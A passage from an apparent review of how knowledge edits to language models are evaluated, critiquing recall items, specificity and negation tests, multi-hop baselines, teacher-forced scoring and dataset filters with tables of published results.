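These failures may mean that the recall item measures an association that belongs to one language. A model could learn where the Louvre is from English text and learn it again from Hindi text, without connecting the two. Its answers would agree before an edit because both sets of documents are right. According to Verma and colleagues, *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) found that consistent answers across languages do not necessarily imply shared representations. An unedited model that names Paris in five languages is therefore weak evidence for an interlingua. On this reading, an English recall item could be a good measure of what the model will say in English without measuring a belief that guides its answers in other languages.

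Alternatively, the model may store the fact once for all languages, and the edit may change only how the model reaches it from the English name. ROME and related methods determine where to write by running the model on the subject's name in the language of the edit. Suppose early layers recognize "Louvre" separately in each script, and later layers look up its location in a common store. An edit attached to the English name would supply "Rome" before that lookup, and the model would still retrieve "Paris" when asked in Hindi.

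Ifergan and colleagues also found that edits transfer better between languages with the same script. This fits the second reading well, since names are often spelled the same in languages that share a script. It doesn't rule out the first, because a model might also learn shared associations for names that look the same. Verma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that representations of subjects and relations largely transfer across languages, and they accept that their own results don't rule out shared facts.

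For German, the second reading is more convincing. English AlphaEdit edits strongly changed German answers, and the mismatch for a German translation was no larger than for a reversed English sentence. For Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two readings. An edit keyed to the English name would fail to reach those languages whether or not the model stored a single copy of the fact, so a fairer test would need to change the fact without starting from the English name's key.

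## Tests on facts and statements that should not change

An edit attached to a subject's name can also change answers to unrelated questions about that subject. Suppose that after an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model answers "Rome" to any prompt that contains "Louvre". It will pass the recall item and every rewording of it, but it will also answer "Rome" when asked who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid. The words "is in the city of" in the recall item make no difference to this model's answer, so the item measures an association with a name and is not evidence of a belief about where the Louvre is.

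Detecting this requires discriminant evidence, from questions that resemble the recall item in some respect but whose answers the edit should leave alone.

### Neighboring subjects

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts keep the relation and the old object but change the subject. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the prompts are about the locations of other things in Paris, such as the Louvre. Researchers still use these prompts; for example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) checks whether the old object still appears in text that an edited model generates from them.

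Neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject, which is a large gap. When ROME edits a fact about the Eiffel Tower, most of the edit carries over to any question about the Eiffel Tower, but little of it may carry over to a question about the Louvre, which has a different key. The prompts therefore test facts that ROME is likely to leave unchanged.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured how edits affect other facts in small models whose knowledge they controlled completely. They invented networks of facts linking 200 entities through 50 relations, and trained models with 6 to 24 layers on three-token statements until the models recalled at least 99% of the facts. After ROME edits, the models still answered correctly for at least 99% of other facts with the same relation, but for only 17% to 57% of other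 facts about the same subject, depending on the model. Missing knowledge can't explain these losses, because the models recalled nearly all the facts before the edits. Awkward wording can't explain them either, because each statement had only one token each for subject, relation and object.

### The edited statement as a distraction

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, noticed early that an edit can change a model's answers about unrelated facts. They used the editing method ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts".

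Their benchmark, CounterFact+, places the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. After an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it still assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English". The table gives the percentage of prompts passed.

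| | GPT-2 XL, prompt alone | GPT-2 XL, edited statement first | GPT-J, prompt alone | GPT-J, edited statement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

On the ordinary prompts, ROME and MEMIT appear to do almost no harm. When the edited statement is placed before the prompt, the score of GPT-J edited with ROME drops by 46 points. The unedited model's score also drops by 20 points, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the edit accounts for about 26 of the 46 points. Constrained fine-tuning loses only about 5 points more than the unedited model, but its edits work on reworded prompts much less often.

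Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the edited and unedited models' probabilities for every possible next token w:

$$\text{NKL}=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^{*}(w)}$$

Here P is the unedited model and P\* the edited one. This measure can detect an edit that makes both "Vatican" and "Rome" more likely. It also handles the repetition problem better, because both models receive the same prompt and the added sentence encourages repetition equally in both. For GPT-J, adding the edited statement raised the divergence about fivefold after ROME edits and elevenfold after MEMIT edits, compared with 1.6-fold after constrained fine-tuning.

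### Other facts about the edited subject

The test still detects failures in a newer model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, applied it to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), editing 1,683 facts one at a time. They added prompts about other attributes of the edited subject. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model must complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is". It passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than "New York". This is a very easy standard to meet, because New York isn't a color. Scores are in percent, and efficacy uses the lenient formula.

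| | Efficacy | Neighboring subject | Neighboring subject, edited statement first | Other attribute of the edited subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.4 | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| ROME with attention limit | 99.8 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| MEMIT with attention limit | 99.8 | 83.0 | 45.6 | 35.4 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model ranked the new object above the true answer on 83% of the questions about other attributes. It behaved almost like the imaginary model that answers "Rome" to everything about the Louvre, but the ordinary neighborhood score of 82.5% does not show this.

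This is a defect of the edit, because the unedited model passed 92.7% of the same questions, so its answers depended on which attribute the question was about. The result shows that a recall item can't distinguish an edited fact from a name association, because both produce the new answer. It doesn't show that recall items measure only name associations in ordinary models.

Wang and colleagues found that the failures were worse when parts of the model attended too strongly to the edited name, so they penalized this during editing (the rows with an attention limit). With MEMIT, the penalty doubled the score on other attributes, while efficacy changed by 0.1 points and paraphrase generalization by 0.7. A researcher who looked only at efficacy and paraphrase generalization would see almost no difference between MEMIT with and without the penalty.

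The severity of the problem depends on the test. RippleEdits' relation criterion also showed heavy losses, but the survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists much milder ones. In its table, the edited model kept 78.9% of the subject's other attributes with ROME and 86.8% with MEMIT. The studies used different questions and scoring rules, and scoring can badly distort specificity results. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that Llama 3's answers matched only about a third of zsRE's specificity answers before any edit.

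### Negated sentences

Another way to test for a name association is to reverse the meaning of the recall item while keeping nearly all its words. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with negation. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, such as adding faint noise to a picture of a panda so that a classifier labels it a gibbon. Both methods look for a small change that produces a chosen output, and the change does not have to work through the meaning of the input.

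They edited Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They took 2,000 facts from each of four datasets and edited them in batches of 100. For each fact, they edited with either the plain sentence or its negation, and tested with either one. For example, they might edit the model to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" and then test it on "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". The table shows the percentage of tests in which Llama gave exactly the new answer after MEMIT edits.

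| Dataset | Plain edit, plain test | Plain edit, negated test | Negated edit, negated test | Negated edit, plain test | Corrected efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |

Liu and colleagues count the new answer as a success when the edit and test sentences match, and as a hallucination when one is plain and the other negated. Their corrected efficacy subtracts each hallucination rate from each success rate and averages the four differences. For CounterFact these are 28.8, 16.7, 28.4 and 16.3, which average 22.6. The average success rate minus the average hallucination rate gives the same result:

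$$\frac{98.2+97.8}{2}-\frac{69.4+81.5}{2}=98.0-75.45\approx 22.6$$

An editor would score 100 if it always produced the new answer in the matching sentence and never in the opposite one, and 0 if its effect did not depend on the word "not".

The other eight methods gave results much like MEMIT's. On CounterFact, Llama completed the negated sentence with the new answer 67% to 77% of the time after a plain edit, and corrected efficacy never exceeded 26.1. With Qwen, MEMIT's corrected efficacy on CounterFact was 15.9.

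#### Editing with a negated sentence

The negated edits gave the most revealing results. Darrieux's mother tongue is French, so "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English" was already true. A model that treated this sentence as information would have no reason to change its answers about her. Yet after such edits on CounterFact, the model gave the new answer ("English" in this example) on 81.5% of the plain recall items.

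This is unsurprising given how these methods work. The key at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so the negation can affect only the search for a new value vector. Any vector that makes "English" likely satisfies that search, including one that promotes "English" in every sentence about Darrieux.

This is a serious problem for the validity of recall items, because the model usually gives the same answer to the plain item after an edit that asserts a fact as after one that denies it. Anyone who treated the item as a measure of belief would conclude that both edits had taught the model that Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

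#### Wiki-Counterfact and the missing control

The Wiki-Counterfact results don't fit Liu and colleagues' statement that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. After plain edits, Llama gave the new answer to 65% to 78% of the plain sentences but only 4% to 8% of the negated ones. Qwen gave it to 2% to 15% of the negated sentences. The paper describes hallucination on this dataset as usually higher than on the others, but it is lower in the results.

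After the same edits, however, the lenient formula shows that Llama still gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 76% to 81% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact sentences. So negation usually stopped the model from writing the new answer, but seldom made the old answer more probable than the new one. Negated edits also did more harm on this dataset than the 4% to 8% suggests, since they changed 34% to 56% of the plain answers. Editing without regard to meaning is therefore common across all four datasets, but calling it a "collapse" is an exaggeration.

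A larger problem is that Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on the negated sentences. Language models have handled negation badly for years, so an edited model might repeat "English" after "is not" only because it would do the same with any well-learned fact.

There seems to be no published reply to the paper, but later work on unedited models provides much of the missing comparison. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They counted only pairs where the model had answered the plain question correctly. On average across their datasets, the models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, the commercial models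 GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated their answers 45% and 34% of the time, respectively.

Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) repeated its answer to 57% of those questions and to 87% of questions from RippleEdits. Liu and colleagues' figure for edited facts on CounterFact, 69.4%, falls between the two. The comparison is loose because the studies used slightly different models and Yoon's team asked full questions, but it gives no reason to think that models repeat their answers under negation more often for edited facts than for ordinary ones.

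Confidence makes the comparison even harder. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, and editing can produce very high confidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the new object to 99.4%. A fair control would use unedited facts that the model recalls with similar confidence.

When an unedited model gives the same answer after "not" is added to a sentence, there is good evidence that it has often processed the negation but that other parts of the network outweighed it. Such errors therefore need not mean that recall items measure loose associations in every model, edited or not. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested unedited models on 648 pairs of sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and its positive version. Llama 3.1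 preferred the right answer in 95.2% of the positive sentences and 50.5% of the negated ones. But adding "not" shifted the odds in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs, often by too little to change which answer came first.

A negated recall item therefore measures both the model's handling of "not" and its knowledge of the fact, which is a case of method variance. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to insert negated facts, but this improved performance on negated text only slightly.

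These objections apply only to negated tests. When the edit is negated but the test isn't, the model has no negation to process as it answers, so that part of Liu and colleagues' argument holds without the missing control.

### True-or-false and multiple-choice questions

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. Strictly speaking, this is convergent evidence, because the edit should change the verdict, but it serves the same purpose here. The correct response is "true", so merely having learned to produce "English" after the name does not help a model answer correctly.

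After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen gave the new answer to 93.4% of recall items but called only 37.3% of the new statements true. For Llama, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. The gap was wider on MQuAKE, where Llama scored 96.7% for efficacy and 32.8% on the true-or-false test.

Liu and colleagues selected statements for scoring in a way that makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. They dropped any statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those that went from true to false and counted them as failures. Suppose an unedited model calls 80 of 100 new statements false and 20 true. After editing, it calls 40 of the 80 true and still calls 10 of the 20 true. The edit has reversed half of the "false" verdicts, but those last 10 statements are dropped, so the score is 40 out of 90, or 44%. They don't report how many statements the models called true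 before editing, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Under the same rule, a model whose verdicts didn't change at all would score 0%. A score of 37.3% therefore means that the edit affected the model's judgments about the statement, though much less than it affected recall.

A more basic weakness is that "true" was always the correct response. On MQuAKE, Qwen edited with EMMET, a relative of ROME and MEMIT, gave the new answer to only 38.2% of recall items but labeled 74.1% of the new statements true. With the other eight methods, it labeled only 12% to 17% true. One likely explanation is that the EMMET edits made the model output "true" for almost any statement. The test can't check this because it contains no false statements.

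Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, avoided much of this trouble by using multiple-choice questions and also testing the unedited model. They inserted 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 with AlphaEdit and two other methods, then asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one. They scored recall on text the model generated by itself. The table shows the results in percent.

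| | New answer to the recall item | New answer chosen in the multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit and RLEdit have similar recall scores, but AlphaEdit raised the multiple-choice score by 46 points and RLEdit by only 8. If RLEdit's gain was small because the model couldn't handle multiple-choice questions, AlphaEdit should have failed as well. The result is evidence against the claim that every edit is an illusion. It is also evidence against treating recall as a sufficient test, since a second question about the same fact showed a difference between the edits that recall did not.

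### Designing better negative items

A good negative item shares only one feature with the recall item, so that a wrong answer suggests which association caused it.

Questions about the same subject but a different relation test whether the edit has linked the subject's name to the new object regardless of the relation. The best ones have the same type of answer as the edit. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may avoid giving "New York" as the tower's color only because the sentence needs a color. If an edit changes a physicist's workplace from Paris to Rome, asking where she was born is a harder test because the answer is also a city. Birthplace and workplace are related, so a small shift toward "Rome" would be reasonable, but the most likely answer should usually stay the same.

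CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are a sensible start for testing facts that have the same object but a different subject. They become more sensitive when the edited subject is also mentioned, but CounterFact+ mentions the new object too, so the model can fail by copying it. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, placing "The Louvre is a museum" before a question about the Eiffel Tower's city would mention the edited subject without mentioning Rome. The test facts must also stay out of the editing data. *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark built from synthetic facts, includes facts with the same object in its fine-tuning data so that they stay unchanged. This may well improve the edit, but those facts can then no longer show whether facts left out of the data also stay unchanged.

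Items with the same words and the opposite meaning are the hardest to write. Negation works only if the unedited model already handles the negated form of that fact. Comparisons avoid "not" altogether. Let A be "The Louvre is closer to Rome than to Paris" and B be "The Louvre is closer to Paris than to Rome". The two statements contain exactly the same words, and a researcher can score the difference in how likely the model is to call each one true:

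$$\Pr(\text{true}\mid A)-\Pr(\text{true}\mid B)$$

A model that firmly places the Louvre in Rome should score close to 1, and one that still places it in Paris should score close to −1. A model whose answers depend only on the names, or are always "true", should score about 0. The unedited model should score close to −1. If it doesn't, it can't make the comparison, and the item should not be used.

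## Controls: unedited facts, filters and scoring rules

A model may fail a question about an edit's consequences because it would fail the same kind of question about unedited facts. To measure how much of the failure is due to the edit, researchers need a baseline from unedited facts and scoring rules that favor neither edited nor unedited facts.

### ROME against the unedited model

MQuAKE provides such a baseline. Its chains contain only facts that GPT-J could recall one at a time, yet Zhong and colleagues found that the unedited model answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions. The right comparison for ROME's 7.4% is therefore 40.5%, not 100%. On that comparison, the edited model kept about 18% of the unedited model's performance. (An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues gave 7.6% and 43.4%, which is almost the same ratio.)

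Some of the ROME edits also failed to take hold. The edited model could recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains. If those chains were typical, a model that combined edited facts as well as ordinary ones would score 0.846 × 40.5, or about 34%, and ROME reached 22% of that:

$$\frac{7.4}{0.846\times 40.5}\approx 0.22$$

The model failed 59.5% of the questions before ROME edits and 92.6% after them, so nearly two-thirds of the failures after editing would be expected without an edit. But its success rate also fell from 40.5% to 7.4%, and the failure rate before editing does not explain that drop.

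Writing out the steps narrowed the gap between the unedited model and the model edited with ROME. The unedited model's score fell slightly, to 39.5%, while the edited model's rose to 19.9%. The edited model's score was therefore about half the unedited model's with written steps, compared with less than a fifth without them.

The 40.5% is probably too high a baseline, because a model can answer some multi-hop questions without combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may have seen the first subject and the final answer in the same training text, or may guess a common answer. They excluded questions whose first subject and final answer might have appeared together. Training text may well mention *WALL-E* near Emeryville, the home of Pixar, but it is unlikely to mention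 the film near Beijing, the answer MQuAKE expects after its edits. If half of GPT-J's successes came from such shortcuts, ROME's 7.4% would be more than a third of what remained. Shortcuts would also explain why written steps helped the edited model but not the unedited one.

### Ordinary facts that models fail to combine

The compositionality gap is the share of multi-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each step separately. GPT-J's gap on MQuAKE is 59.5%. Recent small models still have a large gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step chains. The models answered 19 or 20 of the questions at each step correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. A researcher who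 saw that error after an edit might easily blame the edit.

Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks about a birth year. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Of the models in the study, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. In-context editing therefore needs its own baseline.

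#### Why the second step is harder

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts divided into two groups. The model saw every fact as a single statement, but saw two-step questions only about facts from the first group. It eventually learned to answer new two-step questions whenever the second step used a fact from the first group. When the second step used a fact from the other group, its accuracy stayed near chance, although it could recall that fact perfectly well by itself.

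The model had identified the intermediate entity by layer 5. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about that entity, which they had never learned to do for the second group. For a single-fact question, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to output it. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially when Zhang's team made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four and ran the model's input through them twice.

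An edit usually teaches a fact as a single statement, which is how this model learned its second group. We should therefore expect an edited fact to work badly as a second step, even if the model has learned it as well as any other fact taught that way. The problem also appears outside toy models. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on pretrained models, larger models showed stronger signs of working out the first step but hardly improved on the second.

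An average over all chains hides this difference. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a better design, which separates 240 MQuAKE questions where the edited fact comes first from 359 where it comes second. For each question, the study scores the edited step, the unedited step and the combined question separately. These scores show whether a low combined score arose because the edit failed, because it damaged the other fact, or because the model had both facts but couldn't combine them.

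The closest control for an edited fact is another new fact, taught by ordinary fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports such a test on models including Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. Such failures are therefore normal for newly taught facts, and when they occur on an MQuAKE chain with two edited facts, they are little evidence against the editing method. A chain that combines one edited fact with one from pretraining tests the method more fairly.

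#### Stronger models

Larger models have narrowed the gap. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, had models answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, without writing any reasoning first. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

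| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with filler in the prompt, a count from 1 to 300 that carries no information about the question. Without the filler, Opus 4 scored 17% on two-step questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but Gemini may occasionally have reasoned without returning the text. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Both of the stronger models date from 2025, and newer ones have probably improved further.

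In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Both models could usually recall two facts and combine them, but had much more trouble recalling a fact that depended on a result they had just computed.

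Most editing experiments so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters, for which the baseline is low. A score of 7% would be much stronger evidence against an edit in a model that correctly answers 60% of comparable questions about unedited facts.

#### Reversed facts

The reversal curse is a related gap that involves only one fact. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when the question starts from B. For example, GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother much more reliably than it named her son when given only her name.

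ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so failure on a reversed question doesn't distinguish edited facts from ordinary ones. Training text usually states a famous fact in both orders, as with a country and its capital, so accuracy on famous facts is too high a standard for edited ones. A fairer comparison would use facts that the model has seen in only one order, such as invented facts it was fine-tuned on.

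### Teacher forcing and free generation

The baseline concerns the consequences of an edit, but scores for the edited fact itself can also mislead. Many studies score the new answer by teacher forcing. The evaluator feeds the model the question and the correct beginning of the answer, checks whether the model's most likely next token is right, and repeats this for each token. For an answer of n tokens, the score is

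$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{w}P'(w\mid x,\,o^*_1,\dots,o^*_{i-1})=o^*_i\Big]$$

Suppose the new answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. A model that would have begun with "Albert" gets the first token wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and then "Röntgen" easy to predict. If the model gets both right, it scores 67% for a name it would not have written. Even when the first tokens don't give away the rest, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time, given the correct tokens before it, would write a whole four-token answer correctly only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

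Feeding in the earlier correct tokens of an answer makes no difference when the answer is only one token long, because there are no earlier tokens. About 98% of CounterFact's new answers are one token long under Llama 3's tokenizer, according to the counts in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. In that study, the edited models generated freely, and MEMIT's efficacy on Llama 3 fell from 98% for one-token answers to 89% for four-token answers.

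Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the effect of several such choices. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to insert the right answers to questions that a model had got wrong. The usual editing evaluation gave an average efficacy of about 96% over three models. An evaluation closer to ordinary use gave 38.9% over the same three models and 38.5% for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) alone.

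GRACE and WISE, two methods that keep edits in separate components, pull that average down because they scored between 1% and 22% in the more realistic test. Without them, the average over the three models is about 56%. The drop is still large, but the overall average greatly overstates it for methods like ROME.

The researchers then changed the evaluation one step at a time, testing Llama 3 on 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table gives efficacy in percent, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it. The fine-tuning method is FT-M, which trains only part of the network.

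| Evaluation | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of tokens matched | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation, cut at the length of the right answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
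| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Free generation cost ROME 8 points, but letting the model decide when to stop cost it another 23. With a bare question, the contrast was even greater: free generation cost ROME less than 2 points, and natural stopping cost it 48. (In the main experiment, ROME scored 69.1% on the same model and dataset, well above the 55.6% here. Chance differences between samples can't explain that, so the individual steps are more informative than the final figure.)

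The purpose of the test determines whether an answer that goes on too long should count as a failure. One edited model answered a question about the first physics Nobel Prize with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. That is a bad answer for a user, but it does contain the new fact. Another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which casts more doubt on whether the model had a coherent new belief. The strict score counts both as errors, so it probably understates how often the new fact is present, while teacher forcing overstates it.

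In ripple tests, inflated efficacy scores make the gap between recalling a new fact and using it look too wide. Jung and colleagues scored AlphaEdit with both teacher forcing and free generation after applying all its edits to Llama 3.1 one by one. Efficacy was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% with free generation, while the score on multi-hop questions was 7.9%. Compared with the multi-hop score, the teacher-forced figure suggests that the model can usually recall the new fact but almost never uses it. The gap is still large with free generation, but the model failed to produce the new fact in roughly 40% of cases, so there was little reason to expect it to get the consequences right in those cases.

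Teacher forcing also made the gap between methods look smaller. GLIME led AlphaEdit by less than three points with teacher forcing, scoring 93.7%, but by more than 22 points with free generation, scoring 83.0%. Teacher forcing doesn't always raise scores, however. On reworded questions, AlphaEdit scored 49.7% with teacher forcing and 51.4% with free generation. Feeding in correct tokens can't lower a score by itself, so the two procedures must also differ in how they match answers.

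The timing of the recall test also matters. In the more realistic evaluation by Yang, Sun and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT produced the new answer for at most 0.2% of the edited questions after 1,000 successive edits on QAEdit. A researcher who tests recall right after each edit but tests consequences only at the end would mistake lost edits for edits without consequences.

### Filters that change the questions

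One solution is to test consequences only for edits that worked. RippleEdits does this, and also drops questions that depend on facts the model didn't know before the edit. For example, Cohen and colleagues check that a model can name the new parent's children before asking about the subject's new siblings. Both filters remove failures unrelated to ripple effects, but they mean that different models and methods are tested on different questions.

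The filter on prior knowledge kept 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 XL and 55% for GPT-3. For questions about popular subjects, it kept 71% and 94%. Stronger models are therefore also tested on harder questions that the filter removes for weaker ones. ROME's accuracy on RippleEdits rose with model size. Because the larger models probably had harder questions, the true improvement may be bigger than the published one.

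This filter also sets the unedited score on the remaining questions at 100%, which is an unrealistic baseline. Some of the model's correct answers were lucky or only just ahead of a wrong one, and almost any change to the weights could alter them. To measure how many, a researcher could edit a fact about an unrelated person and ask the same questions again. If this placebo edit lowered accuracy to 90%, 90% would be the baseline for facts that should have stayed the same.

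The filter on successful edits causes a different problem, because failing at hard edits can raise a method's score. Suppose the model gets the consequences right 60% of the time for 50 easy edits and 10% of the time for 50 hard ones. A method that makes all 100 edits then scores 35% on consequences, while a worse method that makes only the easy edits scores 60%.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar case. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The study adapted MEMIT to two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and then added a correction for answers of several tokens. On 100 edits from the popular set of RippleEdits, the correction raised the number of successful edits from 18 to 58 for LLaDA and from 20 to 70 for Dream. But accuracy on logical generalization seemed to fall sharply, from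 33% to 14% for LLaDA and from 50% to 22% for Dream.

The drop disappeared when only edits that had worked both with and without the correction were counted. Both LLaDA versions scored 33% and both Dream versions 50%. The correction had mostly added harder edits to the test. Across all the conditions, including two ordinary language models, the number of edits behind each score ranged from 18 to 99. According to the study, the scores should not be compared without allowing for these differences. The matched comparison shows that selection can account for the drop, but with only nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, it could easily miss a moderate loss.

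Researchers can also avoid the problem by reporting results for all attempted edits, including failures. Multiplying LLaDA's success rates by its logical generalization scores gives about 6% without the correction (0.18 × 0.33) and 8% with it (0.58 × 0.14). These figures are rough because only some edits have logical generalization questions, but by this measure the corrected method is slightly ahead instead of far behind.

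### Three wordings and faulty chains

MQuAKE's scoring is generous because a model needs to get only one of a question's three versions right, so its scores aren't comparable with those from a benchmark that asks each question once. If the three attempts were independent, a 40.5% chance of passing would require only about a 16% chance on each version, since 1 − (1 − 0.16)³ is about 0.41. ROME's 7.4% would correspond to about 2.5% per version. The attempts aren't independent, so the true per-version rates are higher.

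A right answer can also come from wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter score that counts an answer only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. The score is designed for systems that write their steps in a fixed format, so it can't detect a lucky guess by a model that answers without writing out its steps.

Some of the expected answers in MQuAKE are wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found two large problems in the set of 3,000 chains. One is that the edits for one chain can conflict with the expected answer for another. For example, one chain's edit might change a person's citizenship, while another chain's expected answer depends on the original citizenship. Applying the edits for all 3,000 chains together causes this problem in 998 of them. The audit also gives a figure of 76% for the set of real changes,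 but that applies only if researchers also test unedited chains, which the original study didn't do.

These conflicts don't affect ROME's 7.4%, because Zhong and colleagues made the edits for one chain at a time in that experiment. The other problem does affect it. In 672 chains, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain concerns the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three questions ask about Mohler's own religion. Before any edit, the two answers may well be the same, so the model gets credit. After an edit to his employer, the expected answer can change, and a model that correctly gives Mohler's own religion is then marked wrong.

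This error can raise the baseline and lower the score after editing, so it exaggerates the damage. But it can't explain most of the gap. Even if all 672 chains had become impossible after the edits, ROME's score on the remaining 2,328 would be only 9.5%.

The MQuAKE team released a corrected version in 2024 that removed the conflicts between edited chains but left the incomplete questions. Zhong, Lu and colleagues rewrote all the questions with a larger language model and hid any edit that contradicts the chain under test. They could hide edits that a system looks up in a store, but not edits already written into the weights, so they made a separate set of 6,334 chains for weight editing. Jung and colleagues used the corrected 3,000-chain set with weight edits, so some of the multi-hop questions in their study probably still have expected answers that conflict with other edits, which would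 lower the scores of both GLIME and AlphaEdit.

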